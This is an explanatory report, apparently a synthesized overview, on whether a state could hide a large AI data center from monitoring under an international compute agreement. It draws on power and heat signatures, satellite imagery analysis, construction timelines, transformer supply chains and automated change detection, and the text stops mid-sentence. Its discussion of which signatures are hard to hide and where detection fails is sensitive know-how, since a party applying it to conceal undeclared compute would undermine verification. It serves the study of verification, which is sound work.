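# Can a large AI data center be hidden from satellites, heat sensors and power monitoring?

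## What would have to be hidden, and who would be looking?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialised computers that train and run AI models. The largest now draw as much electricity as a big city. Because the most capable models take enormous amounts of computing to train, several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrain AI development by controlling the hardware. A state could sign such an agreement, open its known data centers to inspectors and keep training models at a covert facility, which is a data center it has not declared although the agreement requires it to. How long the facility could stay covert would depend on its signatures, which are physical traces such as heat, cooling equipment or a power line, and on who could notice them.

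### Why an agreement needs to find undeclared sites

Hardware is the natural thing to check because it is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, while chips are physical objects that a verifier can count and a supplier can withhold. It adds that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) accordingly names two violations that a verifier would have to catch: unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centers.

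*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses arms control terms to distinguish correctness from completeness. Correctness means that declared chips do what their owner says they do, and completeness means that the declaration covers every chip that matters. Cameras, meters and inspectors inside declared sites can establish correctness but do little to establish completeness.

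Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail as the parties worry about smaller amounts of computing (the strictest proposal would monitor clusters of just 16 chips). They point out that without this search, the parties would monitor only the hardware that each state chooses to show. They add that if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, the search would cover only chips that already existed when the agreement began.

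### What the buildings contain

The core of the site is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once. The usual point of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which is sold in servers of eight. Nvidia's design guide for large installations puts four of these servers in each rack, and each server weighs 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kW (NVIDIA, 2023). A rack of the next generation holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kW in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A rack in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kW.

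Developers deliberately put the chips close together because fast links are cheapest when they are short. Conventional training needs fast links because all the chips work on a single version of the model and exchange results after every batch of data. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, give copper cable a reach of under 3 metres and the cheaper kind of optical link about 50 metres; optics that reach beyond two kilometres cost more than ten times as much. A developer can spread a training run over many sites with some loss of efficiency, but the usual design puts all the chips, and therefore the whole demand for power, on one campus.

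Electricity reaches that campus at high voltage, and transformers in a substation step it down. Rows of generators, mostly diesel, provide backup power; the plans for one of Anthropic's data centers include 238 of them. To cool the chips, liquid runs through metal plates on them and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries it outdoors to equipment for heat rejection (the removal of waste heat to air, water or ground). Some sites use chillers with evaporative cooling towers, which lose heat by letting water evaporate. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are large boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI notes that the heat rejection equipment has to be outside in either case, because the heat is too concentrated for fans to blow it out through the walls.

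### Power and heat are the same number

A computer turns all the electricity it uses into heat almost at once, apart from a trivial amount that leaves as light in optical fibres or as sound. By contrast, an electric motor turns part of its electricity into motion, and an aluminium smelter stores part of its supply in the metal. NVIDIA's guide lists a server that draws 10,200 watts with a peak heat load of 34,804 British thermal units per hour, which is 10,200 watts in another unit. The pumps, fans and chillers that remove this heat also turn their own electricity into heat, so the heat leaving the whole site matches the electricity it draws.

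NVIDIA asks for about 4.4 cubic metres of cooling air per minute for each kilowatt. At that rate, a single server needs about 45 cubic metres a minute, and 10 MW of air-cooled servers need more than 700 cubic metres a second.

The electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so an operator trying to hide a site has to conceal both the power supply and the heat. The operator can move the heat, dilute it or delay its release, but can reduce it only by computing less or using more efficient equipment. A verifier can observe the same quantity as electricity going in and as heat coming out, and check each observation against the other.

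### From chips to megawatts

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. Facility power is what the whole site uses, including cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database assumes a PUE of 1.2 at full load for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Annual averages are lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days, and Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Small sites with ordinary air conditioning have higher PUEs, and Parshall allows 1.6 for them.

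The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip. A newer chip counts as more than one H100e. By Parshall's figures, eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, equal about 18 H100e.

In a data center with 100,000 actual H100s, the chips draw 700 watts each, or 70 MW together. Patel and Nishball add about 575 watts per chip for the rest of the server (processors, network cards, power supplies), which brings the total to 127.5 MW. They then add roughly 10% for storage, switches and other shared equipment to reach 140 MW, which they round up to about 150 MW. This figure covers only IT equipment, though writers often quote it as the power for the whole site. If the facility draws 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power, it needs 180 to 210 MW. Patel and Nishball's own estimate of annual consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, averages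 about 180 MW.

The other widely used figure is 10 MW for 10,000 H100e, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from the data sheet for the eight-chip server. At the server's maximum rating, 10,000 chips would draw 12.75 MW. Parshall reports that training jobs draw about 80% of the rating, or about 1 kW per chip, so the 10 MW figure is closer to actual use, but it leaves out shared equipment and cooling. The two rules of thumb, 1 kW and 1.5 kW per chip, therefore describe the same hardware but differ in what they include. A complete site with 10,000 H100s would need roughly 18 to 21 MW of capacity.

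Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's current list of the largest sites puts Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, at 946 MW of IT power for 1.112 million H100e, or about 0.85 kW each. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses 824 MW for 1.019 million H100e, or 0.81 kW each. The largest site by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs 1,037 MW for only 818,000 H100e, or 1.27 kW each, so the type of chip matters as well as its age. At the Colossus 2 rate, 100,000 H100e take 85 MW of IT power, compared with 150 MW for the same number of actual H100s. At the same rate, 10,000 H100e take 8.5 MW, or 10 to 12 MW with cooling and losses, so the old rule of thumb is now roughly right for an entire site.

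The power needed for a fixed amount of computing is falling steadily. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that computing per watt in leading systems rose 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement for AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. At those rates, the power needed halves every two to two and a half years. Floor space shrinks too, since a rack of four H100 servers holds 32 H100e and a next-generation rack of 72 GPUs holds about 160. The signatures of a fixed amount of computing therefore get smaller each year.

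That conclusion applies only to a state that can keep buying new chips. An agreement that cut off the supply would favour the verifier, because a covert facility would be left with the hardware it had on the first day and could not become more efficient by upgrading.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, much faster than efficiency has improved, so the largest sites are growing. A state that wanted to match the leading developers in secret would have to hide something larger every year, while one that only wanted to pass a fixed threshold would have less to hide.

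### What each size looks like

The table uses 1.5 kW of IT power per H100 and 0.85 kW per H100e for recent chips. The household comparisons use Parshall's average of 1.2 kW for an American home, and the city comparisons use Epoch AI's estimates.

| IT power | Actual H100s | H100e on recent chips | Uses about as much electricity as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MW | 670 | 1,200 | 800 US homes |
| 10 MW | 6,700 | 12,000 | a town of 8,000 homes |
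| 100 MW | 67,000 | 120,000 | two cities the size of Albany, New York |
| 1,000 MW | 670,000 | 1.2 million | Seattle |

A 1 MW site is unremarkable. Many cities have data centers of up to a few megawatts that rent out racks to small tenants, and a cooling plant of that size would not look odd on a hospital or a hotel. A 10 MW site is a substantial industrial electricity customer. A 100 MW site draws more than three times the IT power of El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American national laboratory that needs about 30 MW by Patel and Nishball's figures. Only a handful of places in the world come near 1,000 MW.

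Which of these would be worth hiding depends on the agreement. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, spread over two years, would take about 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 MW, including cooling. Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4 took about a fiftieth as many operations.

### Who would be looking

States have checked on one another's weapons from a distance for more than half a century. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state uses to check on another without its cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes American and Russian systems that operate outside the other country's territory, including photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance. It adds that both countries would run them with or without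 a treaty. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence and the monitoring of electricity use.

Three kinds of imaging matter most here:

- Optical imaging is photography in visible light. Commercial satellites resolve details well under a metre across, enough to show individual cooling units, but they need daylight and a clear sky.
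- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, and it shows shapes and surfaces without their colours.
- Thermal infrared imaging measures the heat radiation that surfaces give off, from a satellite, an aircraft or a drone. It can show that a roof or a cooling unit is warm, though it cannot look through the roof.

Treaties have protected this kind of monitoring since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon notes was the first to contain such a clause. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, prohibited both interference with national technical means and concealment measures that might impede them, according to the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010). It made exceptions for established practices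 at missile bases and for shelters against the weather. If an AI agreement had the same clause, active concealment (deliberately suppressing or disguising signatures) would be a breach in its own right, while failing to announce a site would breach only the duty to declare it. The exceptions would need careful drafting, since data centers have ordinary commercial reasons to put equipment under cover.

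Others besides governments would be looking. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. Private analysts at Epoch AI compile a public database from commercial imagery, permits and company statements. They estimate that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted communications, human sources and better satellites, but they do not publish their results, so the public evidence is a better guide to what outsiders can find than to what they would miss.

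It also matters whether the observers are searching a whole territory for unknown sites (blind search) or examining a place they already suspect (confirmation). A sensor that is excellent for confirmation can be nearly useless for blind search if thousands of other buildings give the same reading.

### The life of a site

A data center leaves different evidence at different stages of its life. Planning leaves mostly paperwork, such as land purchases, applications for building and air-quality permits, and requests to the grid operator for a connection. A state that builds in secret can keep much of this paperwork out of public files, so private analysts lose a source they depend on.

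The site is easiest to see from above during construction. Epoch AI's overview lists the Abilene campus at 3.5 square kilometres, with around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 and a construction schedule of about two years. Using an existing building makes this stage much shorter. Colossus 2 began with the purchase of a warehouse on 7 March 2025. The chillers installed outside revealed the building's new use, and by 22 August the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 119 air-cooled units with a cooling capacity of roughly 200 MW.

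Equipping overlaps with the end of construction. Transformers, generators and chillers arrive first, then the computers. NVIDIA ships each eight-chip H100 server on its own pallet, so 100,000 chips require 12,500 pallets, weighing about 2,400 tonnes with packaging. For as long as the data center operates, it draws electricity and releases heat continuously, and it needs staff to replace parts that fail.

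A state that builds a covert facility after signing has to get through all four stages while others are watching for it. A state that leaves an existing site off its declaration has only the last stage left. But it probably built that site without trying to hide it, and satellite operators keep their old images.

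## How do analysts recognise a data center from above?

Analysts look for three kinds of equipment around a large, plain building: cooling units, backup generators and a substation. A factory or hospital may have one or two of these, so Epoch AI relies on the combination. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. The generators are also rectangular, but they have no fans and stand in a regular row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. In the United States, a substation looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China, substations are often inside a separate building, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out.

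The main building is less distinctive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide with two case studies by a trained imagery analyst, describes it as the largest structure on the site, usually with a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses also fit that description, but they have trucks and loading bays at their edges, where a data center has machinery.

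### What satellite images can show

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, have a resolution of 10 metres. A site of 100,000 square metres fills 1,000 pixels, enough to show its outline, but the largest cooling fans are only about 5 metres across, too small to make out. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper images, in which a fan of that size is ten or more pixels wide.

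| Type of image | Resolution | What an analyst can make out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 m | Cleared land, the outlines of large buildings, finished roofs |
| Commercial | 50 cm | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers with large fans |
| Sharpest commercial | 30 cm or finer | The small fans on air-cooled chillers, clearly enough to count |

Two Sentinel-2 satellites together pass over the same place about every five days, and more often away from the equator. Clouds obscure many of their images. The large commercial fleets can photograph a chosen place about once a day, but a recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Private analysts therefore buy few. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a campus in Inner Mongolia, covers almost three years of construction with seven high-resolution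 images. A government with its own satellites would have many more.

### From a news story to megawatts

The most detailed public method is the one Epoch AI uses for its database. It usually begins with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another organisation's list. For example, the analysts first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*.

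If a source names only a city or county, analysts search the area by eye in Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images. In Madison County, Mississippi, they noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. When such a search fails, they use AI tools to look for a document that gives the address, such as a building permit.

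Once they have the location, they go back through older Sentinel-2 images to see when the land was cleared and when the roofs went on. They then take a high-resolution image, work out which type of cooling the site uses, count the units and measure them. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it gives the likely capacity of a unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. Two formulas turn that capacity into power:

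IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A data center's cooling capacity is somewhat larger than its IT power because the cooling plant also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

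Epoch AI has found a true cooling capacity for only two sites, and the model was nearly exact for both. For other sites, the analysts compare the model's results with less direct figures, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and the results fall between 77% and 118% of those figures. They disclose that they adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, so it may be less accurate on new sites than this range suggests. Overall, they estimate that a figure for IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction.

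Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a larger error. When the analysts applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the analysts had six estimates of facility power, from sources that included company reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. For an agreement with a threshold of 10 or 100 MW, estimates this accurate would usually be enough to show that a site deserved an inspection.

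### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and the December estimate of its coverage is the 46% mentioned earlier.

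Epoch AI's analysts chose to leave out much of the capacity missing from that figure, so it doesn't mean that they fail to detect more than half of what exists. They generally exclude data centers that opened before 2024, and they work mainly from the largest sites downwards. Coverage also tripled in a year when they put in more effort, so many of the sites absent in 2025 were visible all along, but the analysts had not yet got to them.

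Analysts expect to miss some sites however long they look. Some are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them. Sites below 100 MW attract less attention, and the analysts warn that many of these could add up to a significant amount of computing. Others lack the visible cooling equipment that most data centers have. Amazon's standard data center building has no visible fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Amazon did not choose this design to hide anything, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack.

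### Checking owners' claims in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists study tested how far an analyst can verify an owner's claims from images alone. Its first case was a data center that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The analyst collected free images from May 2024 to November 2025, arranged them by date and compared them with the company's announcements.

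Satellite images support Khazna's first announcement, on 15 October 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed earth, which a sharper image a month later showed to be the beginning of a road. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. The analyst acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures", and images can't show what it meant. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

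The earliest image is more relevant to the search for covert facilities. It was taken on 3 May 2024, months before the company announced anything, and shows some white storage units and two fenced construction yards near a housing development. In hindsight, an analyst can interpret this as the start of a data center, but someone who came across the image in 2024 would have had no reason to think so.

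The second case was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was already running. The analyst tried to identify each feature in an image from 19 October 2025, and found three substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had published its own marked-up image, which confirmed two of the substations and gave the capacity of the larger one as 150 MW. The third substation was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it also supplied 150 MW, which was consistent with the utility's later statements. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

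The company behind Colossus had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a commissioned flight had shown 35. After the public complained, the company began removing the extra turbines, and the October satellite image shows 12. An inspectorate could check a declaration in the same way, by comparing it with a count of the equipment visible from above.

Both cases were easy because the analyst already knew where the sites were and what they were for. The Memphis case is also less independent of Epoch AI than it looks, because the same analyst had helped mark up Epoch AI's images of the site. The images did not show the chips, the racks or how fast the fans were spinning. The number of fans therefore indicates how much heat a site could remove, but is weak evidence of how much it is producing on a given day.

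### Searching without a tip

In almost every case described so far, analysts learned of a site from a document and used images to confirm its location and size. Epoch AI has come closest to searching without a lead. In New Albany, Ohio, its analysts were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. But they were searching a business park in a known data center cluster, and a state trying to hide a data center would have good reason to avoid such a place.

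According to the Federation of American Scientists study, searching optical images for data centers without knowing their location is probably impractical, because even very large ones may look too generic to pick out and smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with none of the usual features. A substation next to a large hall may belong to a neighbour.

Cost is a further obstacle for private groups. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the study. At the lowest price, imaging a country the size of China once would cost roughly $144 million, and analysts would still have to examine all 9.6 million square kilometres. A major power with its own satellites does not pay by the square kilometre, but it has the same amount of ground to examine. It could reduce the work by looking first at places with large power lines, or by screening free images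 for big new roofs and taking sharp pictures only of those.

Software could do some of the examining. *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016), a master's thesis at South Dakota State University, was an early attempt. It used 79 scenes from Landsat 8, an American satellite whose colour images have 30-metre pixels. Buskirk designed two ways of describing a pixel's surroundings in numbers. The first records how sharply the brightness changes around circles centred on the pixel, and at what distance. The second treats the brightness around a circle as a wave and keeps only the strengths of its frequencies, so a building gives much the same numbers whichever way it faces. Buskirk then trained a support vector machine, a standard classification program, on these numbers to separate data centers from other scenes.

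Generators and cooling units are not visible at 30-metre resolution, so the program had to rely on the shape and setting of large buildings, which are the least distinctive features of a data center. Seventy-nine scenes are also very few to learn from. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, any modern attempt would face the same two problems: a reliable program would need a great many training images, and data centers look like other industrial buildings.

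### What changes if the state publishes nothing?

An analyst who looks at a large AI data center in a sharp image will usually recognise it, and that should hold in any country because the chips need cooling everywhere. Epoch AI goes further, arguing that the cooling systems of the largest data centers are too big to miss and that such a project would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. This is less clear, because analysts may not know where to look. The method's success in the United States depends on newspapers, public permits and company disclosures, all of which a state with a covert facility would try to suppress.

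Coverage of China seems much thinner than coverage of the world as a whole. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of the country's AI computing capacity, both about 2.8 million H100e, though its writers trust the figure only to within a factor of ten. Four Chinese sites with recent capacity figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and its site profiles (two Huawei campuses and two in the city of Ulanqab) add up to 305,000 H100e, about 11% of the estimated total.

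Documents were scarce for the Chinese profiles, so the analysts relied more on images. At Horinger, they took coloured smears on the cooling fans as a sign that the buildings were running. The smears appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the blades turn. The analysts also looked for water vapour above the towers and for parked cars. When such signs are missing, they have to assume more. For Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, a profile of one of the Ulanqab sites, they had only four high-resolution images and assumed that each building was operational three months after its structure was complete.

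Even these sites were not secret. Horinger began with an official ceremony, and a local government notice gave one building's completion date. VNET announced its campus as a place to train large language models. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports 62 computing centres in the Horinger development zone and names the companies behind new projects in the region. China is less open than Ohio, but it still advertises its data centers to customers and investors, so they are a poor guide to how hard a hidden one would be to find.

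Nuclear weapons analysts have dealt with deliberate secrecy for much longer than analysts of data centers. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the visual signs of weapons production are subtle, varied and purposely obscured, and there is no automatic way to tell whether a site is active. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how a Federation of American Scientists researcher counts nuclear weapons by combining satellite images with budget documents, treaty data and freedom of information requests. A large data center has more standard equipment outdoors than a weapons workshop, which makes it easier to identify. But analysts still need a lead from another source, which for a government could be an informant or an intercepted message. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite images mainly in combination with inspections of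 suspect sites, and says well-hidden sites with strong security would probably be difficult to find by either means.

### Chips, users and purpose

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. They were too pessimistic about power, which analysts have since estimated with the cooling method, but right about the chips. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened, then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs.

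Inferring computing capacity from power can go badly wrong. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate hardly moved, from 199 to 197 MW. The cooling equipment was the same in both estimates. The analysts had assumed that the site held only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but they now think it holds a mixture of three Ascend models and Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced performance made for the Chinese market. A verifier working from images would do better to state the most computing capacity that a site of that power could contain, and leave inspectors to determine the actual amount.

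Ownership is just as hard to see. The profile of the Ulanqab campus lists ByteDance as both the chip owner and the user, each marked "speculative". Until 30 October 2026, it named VNET as the owner.

The sources disagree a little on whether satellite images can show what a data center is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers them unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. At Horinger, however, Epoch AI distinguished two zones with enough cooling for AI from a third without it. Dense cooling is a fair sign of AI hardware, at least until other kinds of computing need as much of it. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users, and the building looks the same from above either way. If an agreement restricted training but allowed everyday use, the verifier would have to check inside the building to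 see which the chips were doing.

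## Can construction be hidden?

A building site is easier to notice than a finished building because it changes from month to month, and it stays in view for a long time. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. For sites of around a gigawatt, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

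### From cleared land to first power

The Federation of American Scientists analyst's images, used to check Khazna's announcements in Ajman, also show how long each stage of a 100 MW build lasts. The site covers 100,000 square metres. It contained fenced yards in May 2024 and unfinished foundations about 11 months later, in April 2025. On 28 May and 10 June, pale slabs, probably concrete, were spreading over a dark layer, probably asphalt or waterproofing. By 22 August, thin steel supports stood on most of the slabs. A free Sentinel-2 image from 13 November shows a roof well under way.

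Sentinel-2 satellites would have passed over Ajman about 80 times between October 2024 and November 2025. Even if clouds had spoiled nine passes out of ten, about eight clear images would still have shown a very large roof replacing bare ground. A state could build under a shelter, but the shelter would also appear in the images as a large new roof.

| Stage | What is visible | Type of image needed | How long it stays visible |
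| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing and earthworks | Bare soil, fences, new roads | Free 10 m images | About 11 months at Ajman |
| Foundations | Dark and pale layers, layout of the hall | 10 m for the outline, under 1 m for the layout | At least ten weeks at Ajman |
| Steel frame | Columns and their shadows | Under 1 m, or radar | A few months |
| Roof | A large, pale rectangle | Free 10 m images | Permanently |
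| Substation and power line | Transformers, steel frames, pylons | About 50 cm | Permanently, unless indoors or underground |
| Generators and cooling plant | Rows of boxes, fans | 30 to 50 cm | Permanently, if outdoors |
| First power | Warm cooling units | Thermal infrared | While the site is running |

Cleared land is a good sign that construction will follow. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that, of the 136 GW of projects for which the company had identified land clearing, developers had cancelled only one, a 150 MW solar farm. SynMax sells construction monitoring, and its figure may not apply to data centers because it comes from power generation. SynMax also found that the wait between clearing and the first structure can be very long.

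The Ajman images end before the electrical and cooling equipment arrived, but a site in Vineland, New Jersey, shows the last stage of construction. The cloud company Nebius plans six 50 MW units there, and the first was reportedly due to start in October 2025. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site on 9 March 2026. The first unit's rooftop cooling equipment was complete but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. The second unit, reportedly due to start in February, was still a steel frame.

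An ordinary photograph would not have shown that the first unit was idle. A delay like this would give a verifier time to demand an inspection before any training began. But a verifier could not fly a drone over a state that refused permission.

### Why the substation is hard to avoid

A site with 100 MW of IT power needs 120 to 140 MW in all. At 11,000 volts, a common voltage for local distribution, 130 MW means a current of about 6,800 amps in each of the supply's three conductors. A buried cable at that voltage typically carries around 500 amps, so the site would need a dozen or more sets of cables side by side. At 132,000 volts the current falls to about 570 amps, which a single line can carry. Less energy is also lost as heat, because the loss in a given conductor rises with the square of the current. Utilities therefore deliver this much power at high voltage, and the site needs transformers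 near the computers to bring the voltage down.

An existing local grid connection may supply too little power for a large AI data center. In Memphis, the substation already next to xAI's Colossus provided only 8 MW, so the utility had to build two much larger ones.

The electrical equipment is not always obvious from above. The Federation of American Scientists study notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors to control their temperature, and that the cables from a substation to the data hall can run underground. Satellites can photograph the trench for a long buried line while it is open, but once the ground has recovered, the line is much less visible than a row of pylons. Building next to an existing substation shortens the connection, but if that substation doesn't have 130 MW to spare, it will need new transformers, which will be visible unless they are indoors.

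A site with its own power plant could do without the high-voltage line, at least for a while. Epoch AI finds that developers use on-site power mainly to open sooner, and almost always connect to the grid eventually. A state that prioritized secrecy might never connect, but it would then also have to build a power plant.

### Transformers and order books

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) defines a large power transformer as one rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 MW for a data center) or more. Each is designed to order, weighs about 90 to 360 tonnes and can cost millions of dollars. A 100 MW site could use one or two of the smallest of these, plus a spare, or several smaller transformers.

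The heaviest transformers travel on special railway wagons, multi-axle trailers or barges. The journey lasts days at most, so a satellite is unlikely to photograph it by chance. BlackSky, a commercial satellite operator, offers up to 15 images a day, but somebody has to tell it which place to photograph. A transformer is much easier to find once it is in a substation.

An order for transformers may provide an earlier clue than their delivery. The average wait was around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine reports that by the second quarter of 2025 it was 128 weeks in the United States, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers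 and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest.

A 128-week wait for transformers is more than 29 months, about as long as a slow data center project takes from start to finish. An American developer therefore has to order them before clearing the land or buy someone else's place in the queue. A verifier with access to manufacturers' order books could learn of a planned site before satellites could photograph any work there.

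Some countries have few enough transformer factories to make this practical. In 2010, the United States had six plants making power transformers, which met only about 15% of its demand for units of 60 megavolt-amperes or more. Four new or expanded plants opened over the next three years, three of them owned by Portuguese, South Korean and Japanese companies. The country still imports 80% of its large high-voltage units, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a council that advises the US government on infrastructure, calls this dependence a significant national security risk. It would help a verifier, though, because a government that imports most of its transformers can hardly equip a large site without foreign companies knowing about the order.

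But while these companies would know a transformer's rating and buyer, they might know nothing about its purpose. Most large transformers go to grid operators and power stations, so an order from a national grid company would look routine. To find suspicious orders, a verifier would have to match deliveries with substations and ask what each new substation supplied.

This source is much weaker in a country that makes its own equipment. China has a large transformer industry, described in an appendix to the U.S. Department of Energy study. An order from a Chinese state company to a Chinese factory crosses no border and appears in no foreign supplier's books, so an outside government would need an informant or an intercepted message to learn of it. The waiting times above are also mainly American, and a government that controlled its own factories could shorten the warning by moving a secret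 project to the front of the queue.

Suppliers are less likely to notice orders for cooling equipment. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need about 65 air-cooled chillers the size of those at Colossus 2, or four cooling towers as large as Google's in Omaha. Chillers are standard products that fit on a truck, and hospitals, factories and shopping centers buy them too. An order for 65 large ones would stand out, but several smaller orders placed with different makers probably wouldn't. Cooling equipment is therefore better evidence once it is installed than when it is ordered, although a site with towers usually keeps its chillers indoors, where satellites can't count them.

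### Automated change detection

No team of analysts could watch every building site in a large country by eye. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) describes image archives already so large that people can hardly examine everything available for one area. Software can search the images first using change detection, which compares images of the same place over time to find new activity.

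The simplest method subtracts one image from another and flags the pixels that differ. But clouds, shadows, seasons and small errors in lining up the images also make pixels differ. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert (2025), in *Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting*, trained a model to predict from earlier Sentinel-2 images what the latest one would look like if nothing had happened. Differences between the prediction and the real image reveal changes. Their method detected changes about three times fainter than the methods they compared it with could detect. They tested it on sudden changes, so it should work better for detecting the clearing of a field than the gradual construction of a building.

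The most relevant research comes from SMART, a program funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues) describes the program's first task, finding heavy construction on sites larger than 8,000 square metres. The Ajman site is about twelve times that size. The researchers had hoped to label many phases of construction, but settled for site preparation, active construction and completion because people could not reliably tell the many phases apart in the available images.

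Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, built a system for SMART that works in two steps:

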